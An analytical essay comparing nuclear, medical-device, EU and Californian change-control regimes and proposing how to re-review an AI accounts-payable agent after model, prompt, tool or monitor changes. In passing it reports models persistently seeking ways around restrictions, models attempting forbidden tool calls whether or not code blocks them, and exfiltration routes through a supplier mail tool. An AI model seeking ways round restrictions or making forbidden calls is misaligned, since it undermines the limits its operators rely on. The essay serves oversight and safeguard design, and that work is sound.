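An American nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its final safety analysis report describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents the owner has analysed. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, published in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the owner change what that document describes without asking the NRC, with two exceptions. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

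- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed,
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions,
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident,
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction,
- create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any analysed,
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any analysed,
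- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material,
- depart from the method of analysis that the safety case relies on.

The owner applies these criteria itself. It must keep a written evaluation of why each change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

A change that meets even one criterion needs review, even if it brings improvements elsewhere. In the 400-invoice example, the new configuration did slightly better overall but much worse on changed bank details. If the company treated the note about a changed account number as equipment important to safety, that decline would be far more than minimal, and the finance department could not approve the new model on its own.

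Many changes never reach the eight criteria, because staff first screen out those that have no adverse effect on a function described in the safety analysis. NEI, the industry's trade association, explains how to do this for software in *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). The NRC endorsed a version from a few months later, with clarifications. NEI warns that one digital component may not be equivalent to another, because it may behave, respond or fail differently. But it does not treat every software change as adverse. Staff can screen out a relatively simple change if, for example, the new component has a narrow scope, a simple internal design and few functions, and they can test it comprehensively. A long operating history also helps. Unlike a sensor that reads one signal and sends out one value, a language model would do badly by nearly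 all of these standards, so a reviewer who followed NEI's guidance would be unlikely to screen out a model swap.

Smaller edits might or might not screen out. NEI gives replacing instantaneous readings with averages over time as an example of a potentially adverse change. Changing an agent's harness to give the model a summary of an email thread instead of the thread itself is similar. An edit to the date format on draft payments would probably screen out, as long as no monitor reads the date.

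NEI also pays close attention to software that several safeguards share, because one fault can disable them all. If the accounts-payable agent and its monitor run on the same model, replacing that model could make the agent miss a changed account number and the monitor miss the agent's mistake. For nuclear equipment, NEI accepts using different software in each channel as a solution. Using language models from different suppliers gives weaker protection, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

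### New kinds of accident

The criterion about accidents of a different type is the most useful one for new tools. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021) describes these as accidents that are distinct from those already analysed, similar to them in frequency and significance, and in need of a new analysis rather than a revision of an old one. A burst in a new pipe does not count if the owner has already analysed a burst in a larger pipe in the same area.

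The original accounts-payable agent could not send data out, so its hazard analysis would not have covered the theft of suppliers' bank details. The tool for writing to suppliers makes that theft possible, which is a new type of accident however well the tool works. A second mail tool, added later with tighter limits, might be like the smaller pipe. The reviewer could rely on the existing analysis if it already assumed that an attacker could send any message to any address.

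The NRC accepts a two-part test for whether a digital change could cause a malfunction with a different result. The owner needs an amendment if the change invalidates a basic assumption of the earlier evaluation, or if the plant would no longer meet the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis. The basic assumptions include that other protective equipment will work. A test like this could have stopped the powder change at Baltimore, but only if someone had written down that the agitator had to keep the material mixed.

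The acceptance criteria must come from the plant's own safety documents, so an owner cannot pick a convenient standard from elsewhere after seeing the results. The finance department could copy this by recording its pass marks in the hazard analysis before anyone proposes a new model.

Under the NRC's guide, a change that makes operators slower to respond also generally needs a full evaluation, unless the safety analysis specifies a response time and the new one stays within it. The clerk has the opposite problem, because a faster model leaves less time for each draft, but a specified time would help here too. If the hazard analysis states that the clerk needs two minutes per draft, a reviewer can work out whether a tripled drafting rate still allows that, rather than guessing.

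The criterion about methods of analysis stops an owner from making a plant look safer by changing the calculation. NRC staff explained in 1997 that an owner has to use the same valid method to analyse the plant before and after a change. A finance department that replaced its model and its automated judge in the same week would break this principle.

### Problems with the nuclear test

The owner compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes earlier changes, so small increases can accumulate. Ten changes that each raise a failure rate by 5% raise it by 63% in total. A plant might take years to make ten such changes, but a company could make ten to an agent in a month, so a report every two years would come much too late.

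Even experienced engineers find the test hard to apply to software, and the regulation gives no number for "minimal". NRC inspectors found that some plants had evaluated and documented digital changes inconsistently, which is one reason the guidance has grown so long.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional method for deciding which changes need review. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, plant owners could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or release radioactive material early. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted it in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection.

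The NRC's text lets owners use these estimates only for accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions, although Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* suggests that they could use them for the consequences of accidents too. In *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting in August, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026. It was still seeking comments on whether the change would work for digital systems.

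No company has a comparable risk model for an invoice agent. The department can estimate how often the agent misses a changed account number, but nobody knows how often fraudsters will submit one. For now, the department would have to judge from its measurements what counts as "more than minimal", because it can't calculate the risk.

The NRC would also let owners adopt new methods of analysis without getting approval for each one, as long as it had approved their process for checking them. American medical device regulators already take a similar approach to changes in AI software.

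### Approval in advance for medical devices

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that uses AI, that could mean a submission each time the maker retrains the software. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting the FDA's agreement to a set of changes before the maker carries them out. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

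- a description of the planned modifications,
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them,
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the modifications in the plan without further submissions. The plans are for significant modifications, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A change outside the plan may still need a submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs one, and duties on labelling and quality systems.

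A plan for the accounts-payable agent might allow the department to install later versions of the same supplier's model if the agent's tools and permissions stayed the same. The methods section would specify the 400 scenarios, the number of repeats, and a minimum score of 90% on changed bank details. The impact assessment would list the safeguards that depend on the model and explain how the tests would reveal a failure in each. The new configuration scored below the 90% minimum, so this plan would not allow the department to install it.

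The nuclear test also stopped this model, but the two methods can give opposite answers. The nuclear criteria compare the changed system with the existing one, while a plan like this compares it with a fixed pass mark:

| Score on changed bank details | Nuclear test | Plan with a 90% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 95% before, 72.5% after | Needs outside approval | Not allowed |
| 95% before, 91% after | Needs outside approval, since failures nearly double | Allowed |
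| 85% before, 88% after | Allowed, if no other criterion applies | Not allowed |

Allowing a drop from 95% to 91% looks like a mistake if the company has come to depend on the higher score. A plan could avoid this by also limiting how far the score may fall. Blocking a rise from 85% to 88% looks perverse, since the department would have to keep the worse model, but it does call attention to the present agent never having been good enough.

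A plan's main weakness is that the people writing it have to foresee what could go wrong. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would also have passed under a plan that used the same tests OpenAI ran. The FDA wants the impact assessment to cover the combined effect of all the planned modifications. That addresses part of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the assessment could still miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

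The plan also assumes that the maker decides when a change happens. A hospital device maker validates new software before releasing it. If the accounts-payable agent uses a general model name, the department can test the supplier's update only after it has taken effect. This kind of plan therefore requires a pinned model version.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or judges whether people are creditworthy. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

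Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change the provider planned and assessed at the start is therefore not a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn in use. This resembles the FDA's scheme, but the Act relies less on outside approval. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

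An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the concept of substantial modification.

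The definition refers to the whole AI system, so a new model, a prompt edit and a new tool can all qualify. The Act's recitals give a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. But paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the accounts-payable agent could probably get a new model every week without an assessment.

A change of purpose can matter more than any of these technical changes. Suppose a company rewrites a few lines of the system prompt so that the agent ranks job applications instead of matching invoices. The model and most of the harness are the same, but the agent is now doing high-risk work. Article 25 treats the company that changed the purpose as the provider, so it would take on the provider's duties.

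### Modified models under European and Californian law

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies build agents on. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had duties that include keeping technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, evaluating and reducing serious risks. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

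If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant threshold in the guidelines or the Act. For the most powerful models that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the modification would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Further training a bought model on a company's own invoices would use a tiny fraction of that. Editing a prompt or adding a tool uses no training operations.

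This threshold is easy to apply and keeps thousands of small companies from taking on duties meant for large laboratories. But it is a poor guide to behaviour, because a short round of extra training can considerably change a model's dispositions. The guidelines also treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Successors built on one base model may therefore count as one model in law, even if they have different names and faults.

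The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models takes more account of how people use them. Developers who sign it agree to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, and the code lists access to additional tools as one possible cause. But a developer may never learn which tools a customer has connected.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

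The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires the large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. Developers can therefore set different thresholds, and each has some reason to set a high one. But the public can read the criteria and complain if a developer ignores them. A developer that publishes an alarming report may still release the model, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but not to get permission.

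These rules require nothing of the finance department, because it has not trained a frontier model. The department can still benefit by reading the supplier's report before switching models, but a report about catastrophic risks will contain little about altered account numbers.

### Developers' own policies

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability for which the company has no adequate safeguards report. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances what OpenAI's systems can do, even if only staff use it. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, also qualifies if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Incremental updates qualify if they bring an unexpectedly large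 increase in capability.

Changes to a harness or its tools can therefore trigger a new evaluation by OpenAI. The condition that the earlier reports no longer apply is close to the NRC's test of basic assumptions. But someone has to notice that the assumptions have failed, and OpenAI can discover an "unexpectedly" large increase only by testing the update at least briefly.

Anthropic used to have a more mechanical trigger. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. The time limit was crude but sensible, because Anthropic had no good way to measure the combined effect of those smaller improvements. It addresses the problem of accumulated small changes, which the nuclear test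 does not handle well.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one built around published Risk Reports, which explain its models' risks and why it considers them acceptable. The decision to review a new model now depends more on judging whether the model changes that explanation than on a fixed multiple of computing power.

Both companies' policies concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A change can therefore break a customer's safeguard without altering any conclusion in the developer's risk assessment. Anthropic also runs broad evaluations after every edit to Claude Code's system prompt. This practice is more relevant to ordinary customers, but Anthropic adopted it in response to complaints about quality, not because of its scaling policy.

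### Three changes to the accounts-payable agent

The table applies each test to three changes the finance department might make. The nuclear and medical entries are hypothetical, because those tests do not cover the agent. The other entries apply to the actual agent, which is probably not high-risk and runs on a supplier's model.

| Test | The new model from the 400-invoice example | An edit to the system prompt | A tool for writing to suppliers |
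|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Outside approval | Outside approval only if it meets one of the criteria | Outside approval |
| FDA change control plan | Not allowed under the plan | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | New submission, unless the plan covers it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing | Nothing, unless the agent's purpose becomes high-risk | Nothing, unless the agent's purpose becomes high-risk |
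| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties for the supplier only | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Report by the supplier, if the law covers its model | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI supplies the model | Evaluation by OpenAI, if the model qualifies | Nothing | Nothing |

The tests give different results for the new model mostly because they examine different things. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models concern the model and its developer, so the relevant event is the release of the new version, not the finance department's decision to install it months later. The nuclear criteria concern the whole installation, so installing the model is the change that needs an evaluation. A supplier could meet all its duties for a new model that is good in itself but works badly with this company's monitor and clerk.

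The tests also measure importance differently. Measured by training compute, the new model is a very large change and the new tool is not a change. Under the nuclear criterion about new types of accident, the tool may be the more serious change. Under the FDA's method, the treatment of each change depends on whether the department had planned for it, so an ambitious plan could include both.

AI law therefore leaves the operator of an ordinary agent almost entirely free to change its prompts and tools. Data protection law or the company's contracts may still impose duties, particularly when a new tool handles personal information. Extending the EU's high-risk rules to every office agent would be excessive, because most edits do little harm and a formal assessment would cost more than many of the agents are worth. But the developer doesn't see those edits, so nobody will review the new mail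 tool unless the company's own rules require it.

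## Choosing the re-analysis a change requires

A company's rule for changing its agents has to identify which changes matter and which parts of the earlier analysis each one puts in doubt. Published advice mostly helps with identifying the changes. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents in drug development, recommends validating an agent again after material changes to its models, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions or intended use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, recommends an impact analysis for every change that affects safety. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to a robot's physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may call for a new evaluation of the whole system. A finance department would still have to work out which targeted tests to run.

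The scheme below is one way to do that. Most of its parts come from published work, but no standard prescribes the combination, and nobody has tested it on working agents.

### Screening questions

Whoever proposes a change should answer five questions before anyone runs a test:

- Does it add an action, a data source or a way for data to leave?
- Does any safeguard rely on how the changed part used to behave?
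- Could the agent become more capable or more persistent?
- Can somebody undo the worst effect?
- Are other changes pending?

If nobody knows an answer, the reviewer should assume the worse one.

The question about actions and data comes from Willison's account of how attackers steal data through agents. The one about safeguards comes from the powder change at Baltimore and the NRC's test of basic assumptions. The one about persistence comes from the OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around restrictions. The question about reversibility appears in several published schemes. The one about pending changes follows advice on reorganisations from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which warns that making too many changes at once leaves too little attention for each. Choosing these five was a judgement, and a hospital or a bank might add others.

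The question about safeguards is the hardest to answer, because people rarely write down what a safeguard relies on. The clerk will often know this better than the developer. If the clerk says "I only open the drafts that have a note on them", the reviewer has found an undocumented assumption about the model.

To answer the question about undoing, the reviewer should consider the worst outcome the agent could cause, even if a person would also have to make a mistake. For the accounts-payable agent, this is a payment to a fraudster, even though the agent cannot send money itself. Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent on what it could reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed, not only on what its normal workflow allows. They raise the score by up to half if the agent's actions are hard to reverse. In *Recursive Governance*, a scheme for banks, Narayanan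 and Nagaraj (2026) give a tool that makes irreversible changes ten times the weight of one that only reads internal data.

Pending changes matter because companies often release several together. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs the history of Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between 26 March and 31 August, its code repository received 27 groups of changes, about one every six days. Only three releases in that time brought development work that affected behaviour into the live system, and each combined several changes. The April release included a new voice model and a large rewrite of the prompt. A test of the new prompt with the old voice model would have covered a configuration that never went live.

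### What to repeat after each kind of change

The table gives a starting point for seven kinds of change. "Full" means repeating the whole analysis, "part" means repeating only the items the change affects, and a dash means the old analysis is still valid. Screening answers can raise an entry but not lower it.

| Change | Hazard list | Route count | Safeguard tests | Behavioural comparison | Memory checks | Monitor calibration | Staff instructions |
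|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Full | – | Full | Full | Full | Full | Part |
| Same-family update | Part | – | Full | Full | Part | Full | Part |
| Prompt edit | Part | – | Part | Part | – | Part | Part |
| Reasoning or context setting | Part | – | Part | Full | Full | Part | – |
| New tool or data source | Full | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
| Wider permission | Part | Full | Full | Part | – | Part | Part |
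| Altered monitor | Part | – | Part | – | – | Full | Full |

The hazard list records each hazard and the assumptions behind its safeguards. Safeguard tests are attempts to defeat each safeguard. Memory checks show whether the agent can still use its stored notes and whether its rules remain when the harness shortens the history. Monitor calibration measures how much planted misbehaviour a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

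When the model changes, someone has to reread the whole hazard list because any entry may depend on a weakness of the old model, such as losing track of long email threads. Every safeguard needs a new test because a more persistent model may find a gap that the old one never tried. The routes don't need to be recounted, since the agent has no new connections. But the new model may obey a hidden instruction that the old one ignored, so the safeguard tests should include attacks along the existing routes. The memory checks have to be run in full because the new model inherits notes it did not write.

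The behavioural comparison is run in full because the old model's logs cannot replace it. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes with the recorded inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none, although all the agents in the study used models from one family. The log therefore could not be used to assess the new model, which would have had to run each task from the first step.

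A new model requires full recalibration of the monitor because the monitor compares the agent with a baseline of normal behaviour taken from the old model. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor that turns the model's written reasoning into vectors and measures how far recent reasoning has moved from an approved average. They discard that average whenever the model version changes, since otherwise the monitor might raise false alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage.

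For a **same-family update**, most entries are as demanding as for a new model because a small change in version number has not reliably meant a small change in behaviour. The entries for the hazard list and memory are lighter, based on a guess that a closely related model will have similar limits and read the old notes in a similar way. If a sample of either shows otherwise, the reviewer should use the row for a new model.

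A change to a reasoning or context setting requires a full comparison that includes long, interrupted and resumed runs, because some faults appear only in those runs, as the caching fault in Claude Code did. It also requires full memory checks, because shortening the history can remove a rule.

**New tool or data source.** A tool can create kinds of accident that are missing from the hazard list. It can also combine with every existing source and store, so this change requires the full route count. Staff need full instructions because the tool gives the agent work that a person used to do, and someone has to deal with the results.

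**Wider permission** requires a full route count, because new access can expose a new store or open a new channel. It also requires the full safeguard tests, because the old limit may have been stopping attempts that nobody noticed. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models tried forbidden calls about as often whether or not code blocked them, so removing a block can turn all those attempts into actions.

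**Altered monitor.** A changed monitor needs full calibration because its old catch rates are weak evidence of how it will perform at new settings. It also needs full staff instructions because staff have to know what each alert means and how to respond. Old logs are more useful for this kind of change. If a stricter monitor only ends runs, the log shows which past runs it would have ended. The log has to record when each harmful step happened to show whether the monitor would have acted in time. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a log with this detail supported a claim that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs, while the lowest limit supportable without it was 15.9%. Telling the agent about its monitor also counts as a prompt edit. When the researchers did this, more runs aborted than they had predicted from the logs.

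The entries for a prompt edit are the least reliable in the table, because a prompt edit can affect almost anything the model does.

### Three changes to the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the finance department proposes three changes in one month: a cheaper model, the tool for writing to suppliers, and a sentence in the system prompt, "Contact staff only when you cannot complete an invoice without them." The department has agreed to install the model separately but plans to release the sentence and the tool together.

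| Screening question | Cheaper model | Sentence in the prompt | Tool for writing to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an action, a data source or a way out? | No | No | Yes, it sends mail |
| Does a safeguard rely on the old behaviour? | Yes, the note, the clerk's time per draft and the monitor | Yes, the questions are a safeguard | Yes, some approvals assumed data could not leave |
| More capable or persistent? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
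| Can somebody undo the worst effect? | No | No | No |
| Other changes pending? | No | Yes | Yes |

**The cheaper model** needs the full re-analysis for a new model. The department runs its 400 scenarios once on each configuration, then runs the 40 on changed bank details ten more times on each, for a total of 1,600 runs. It also gives the new model invoices it cannot complete, to see whether it stops. To check memory, the department asks questions that depend on inherited notes such as "Supplier changed banks in March, confirmed" and sees whether the model treats "confirmed" as proof. To check the monitor, it plants altered account numbers and counts how many of the new model's notes the monitor recognises. If the new model drafts faster, the clerk's instructions need a limit on drafts per hour.

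The department can skip the route count and, because the payment tool's code hasn't changed, the tool's ordinary software tests. It still has to repeat the attempts to get around the tool's block on unapproved payments.

The eleven-word sentence has a sensible purpose, since clerks dislike answering questions about cost codes. But the agent's questions also alert a person when something looks wrong. An agent that follows the new sentence literally will ask only when it cannot complete an invoice, so it won't ask about a changed account number, because it can always complete the invoice by using the new number.

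Suppose the agent asked staff 200 questions last quarter: 170 about cost codes and missing order numbers, and 30 about changed account numbers or unknown suppliers. After the edit, the total falls to 80. This 60% reduction is a success if the agent still asks all 30 of the important questions, which are the ones about account numbers and suppliers, but if it asks only 18 of them, it has made 12 risky decisions alone. A manager who sees only the total can't tell which of these happened.

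This prompt edit therefore needs more re-analysis than the starting entries for prompt edits require. Because a safeguard relies on the changed behaviour, the department needs the full behavioural comparison and has to retest every safeguard that begins with a question to the clerk. It should rerun the 200 invoices from the beginning, since the new sentence is in the prompt from the first step, and count the two kinds of question separately. It also needs to correct the staff instructions, because a clerk who has learned that the agent asks when it is unsure will assume it is confident when it doesn't ask.

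A two-page list of cost-centre abbreviations would be a far longer edit but would probably need only the starting entries. A narrower sentence, such as "Don't ask about cost codes; use the supplier's usual one", would also need less analysis. It would remove most of the nuisance without affecting the important questions.

Adding **the tool for writing to suppliers** requires a full review of the hazard list. New entries would include sending bank details to a stranger, promising a payment the company has not approved, and revealing to a fraudster which invoices the agent treats as doubtful. The route count rises from zero to six. The safeguard tests should include a message to an unlisted address and an attempt to create a supplier record and then write to that supplier. The behavioural comparison can be partial, because the agent reads invoices as before, but it should measure how often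 the agent writes to a supplier in cases where it used to stop. The monitor has to cover outgoing mail. Clerks need to know who answers a supplier's reply and who may confirm a change of bank details.

The sentence and the tool create another hazard when combined. For an agent that should avoid bothering staff and can write to suppliers, the obvious way to resolve a changed account number is to email the supplier. A fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox will confirm the new number. The agent would then record the change as confirmed, and its note to the clerk would be more reassuring than before. Testing either the sentence or the tool alone could easily miss this, so the department should test them together if it intends to release them together.

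### Two published rules

Narayanan and Nagaraj require the bank to suspend an agent as soon as the supplier releases a new version of the model behind it, discard the monitor's baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. The most important agents, in Tiers 1 and 2, get no waivers. Any edit to the system prompt also requires validation. The bank stores a hash of the approved prompt, and if the running prompt doesn't match it, the agent stops.

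*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* relies on rerunning a fixed test suite, not on automatic suspension. The tester looks for broken constraints, such as a weaker refusal, rather than differences in wording. The framework also suggests matching the amount of testing to the change. A new model supplier or a wider purpose might require the full suite and new attempts to attack the system, while a minor prompt change might need only part of the suite and some monitoring.

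| | *Recursive Governance* | Risk-based framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | Suspend, then validate again | Rerun the frozen suite, with attack tests if the supplier is new |
| Sentence in the prompt | Validate again | Possibly only part of the suite |
| Tool for writing to suppliers | Rescore the agent's risk | Full suite and attack tests, if it counts as a wider purpose |

Suspending the agent makes most sense when the new version is already running, because each hour of use adds decisions made by an untested version. If the department has pinned its model, the old version can keep working while staff test the new one. Suspending the agent would then only create a backlog, which is also a hazard because clerks who have to catch up on three days of invoices will rush.

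The strict rule may also be weaker than it sounds. The validation tests it requires depend on the agent's tier, which comes from a score for impact, autonomy and tools. On the published scales, the accounts-payable agent might get 5 out of 10 for impact, because a person acts on its recommendations, and 2 out of 5 for autonomy. Its tools for looking up suppliers, drafting payments and creating records add up to 5.5. The formula gives 0.6 × 5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 8.2, below the 15.2 needed for Tier 2, so the agent would be in Tier 3 and need only a check on the overall pattern of its outputs. A new model that flagged the same share of invoices as the old one could pass this check even if it flagged the wrong invoices. The suggested settings also check a Tier 3 agent's prompt and model version only once a week.

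Adding the tool for writing to suppliers raises the score to only 10.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj deliberately limited the weight of tools so that an agent with dozens of harmless ones would not rank as dangerous. But the formula adds each tool separately, so it does not account for the six routes this tool opens for data to leave. The agent reaches Tier 2 only if the scorer also notices that nobody reviews the messages and raises the autonomy score to 4, which brings the total to 16.2.

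The risk-based framework has a different gap. Its list of reasons to rerun the suite leaves out changes to tools, permissions and monitors, because the framework grew out of a help assistant in clinical research software that only answers questions. A frozen suite is also poorly suited to testing a new tool, because its cases predate the tool. The framework does turn newly discovered attacks into permanent tests, which helps later.

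Neither rule is based on whether a safeguard depends on the part that changed. *Recursive Governance* would treat a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt the same as the sentence about contacting staff, and both could pass as minor tweaks under the risk-based framework. There is little evidence that either rule works in practice. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents with artificial vectors and no language model, which shows that their formulas work as designed but not that the rule prevents harm. The risk-based framework sets no thresholds, and its paper acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

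### Small changes that add up

Screening examines one proposal at a time, but a series of individually harmless changes can be dangerous together. Safety engineers call this creeping change. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) describes it as a gradual, unplanned accumulation of small changes that can amount to a significant one.

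*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes two fatal accidents. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan after a fuel leak or overflow, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks had increased fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year, but nobody had analysed the trend because each leak seemed low-risk. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Temporary trailers for maintenance workers had stood near hazardous equipment during shutdowns for 30 years, and nobody had questioned it. *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production* describes a less deadly case, which began when a small aircraft lost power after take-off in Australia in 1999. A series of changes in how a refinery made the fuel had let a corrosion inhibitor carry over into the fuel, and up to 5,000 aircraft had to stay on the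 ground.

For the accounts-payable agent, the series of changes might begin in January with shorter notes. In March, a new screen shows only the first line of each note. In May, a faster model doubles the number of drafts per hour, and in July, a higher run limit lets the agent finish complicated invoices that it used to hand over. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step. By August, the clerk has half the time to check each draft, sees one line of explanation, and receives harder cases.

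Comparing each configuration only with the one before it hides this kind of decline. Suppose the department lets the score on changed bank details fall by one point at each change. Six changes can take it from 95% to 89% without breaking the rule. If the department also compares each version with the one it last reviewed in full, and allows a total fall of two points, the third change will fail. These comparisons measure only the agent, so to check the clerk, the department can compare the share of planted false invoices the clerk caught this year with last year's.

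A full review should therefore happen periodically, even if every change has passed. The American chemical rule, which OSHA (2019) quotes in a letter, requires employers to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years. The federal Risk Management Program, in a copy published by J. J. Keller, also requires a hazard review every five years and at every major change. The operator must resolve the issues found in the review before starting the changed process. Five years is far too long for an agent, because at Zara's pace its owner would record more than 300 groups of changes in that time. AWS suggests checking periodically, for example every quarter, that an agent still fits the company's procedures and policies.

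For the accounts-payable agent, a full review would be reasonable at the earliest of these:

- a year since the last full review,
- ten screened changes since then,
- a fraud or near miss that involved the agent,
- a change in how the company approves payments.

The year and the ten changes are judgements with no data behind them. The last item is on the list because the agent can become unsafe while its configuration stays the same. For example, if the company removes a second approver, every hazard that person helped control needs to be analysed again.

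The review can be short. Goff and Holroyd spent a day at each of three industrial sites, using a list of keywords to prompt engineers, managers and people who ran the equipment to discuss what had changed. The method worked best on a whole site or a large section, where many changes could have interacted. Scoring each problem for frequency and severity added little, so they dropped it. One site had recently updated its conventional hazard study, but the group still found problems, some of them caused by changes made to solve other problems. Groups in the trials also found a safety study that had stalled because the person responsible had moved to another job. The trials had no comparison group, so they don't show how much an ordinary review would have missed.

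The finance department could do the same in an afternoon with the clerk, the developer and someone who knows about fraud. They would read a year's changes and compare the hazard list with the system now running.

### When releases come faster than reviews

Models, prompts and tools change too often for most companies to repeat every analysis after every change. AWS warns that when a change is urgent, teams bypass a process that is too cumbersome.

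But a company doesn't have to install every change as soon as it exists. If Zara's developers had bundled their changes into three major releases, they would have needed only three large re-analyses in five months. Bundling makes a bad result harder to trace to its cause, but a department can usually test the bundle first and separate the changes only if it fails. A company can also skip model versions. Installing every second version halves the number of upgrades to review, though each one may change the agent's behaviour more.

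Computers can do most of the repeated work. The 1,600 runs for the cheaper model can happen overnight. Staff are needed to reread the hazard list, examine cases where the old and new versions differ, and talk to the clerk, and they can use the screening answers to decide where to focus. AWS recommends tracking how long approvals take and revising a process that is too slow or catches too few problems. If ten consecutive reviews of one kind of edit have found nothing, the department has some reason to lighten that review.

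The objection still holds in some cases. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that software teams saw their agents get better or worse after a supplier updated a model, even though the teams had changed nothing else. Teams can't schedule those changes. An urgent security fix can't wait for a full comparison either. And if a company wants to change its agent every day and also let it take irreversible actions without approval, no scheme will leave enough time for the reviews, so the company has to release changes less often or reduce what the agent may do.

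### What each shortcut leaves uncovered

Companies can reduce the work further by sorting agents into tiers, approving certain kinds of edit in advance, or adding safeguards that don't depend on the model.

A company with 50 agents needs something like tiers to direct effort towards the agents that could do the most damage. But modest changes in scoring can move an agent to a different tier. Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply by factors for reversibility, transparency and effects on patients. An agent that sends email within fixed limits scores 7 for autonomy. Because a sent email can't be recalled, they multiply this by 1.5 to get 10.5, which is high risk. With the smaller multipliers they tried as a check, the same agent scores 8.75, which is moderate risk. Three of their four examples dropped a category under those multipliers. They say the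 numbers are illustrative and that organisations should set their own, but this lets an organisation choose numbers that spare it work. Tiers are also assigned to agents rather than changes, so they don't account for an unusually dangerous edit to a low-tier agent.

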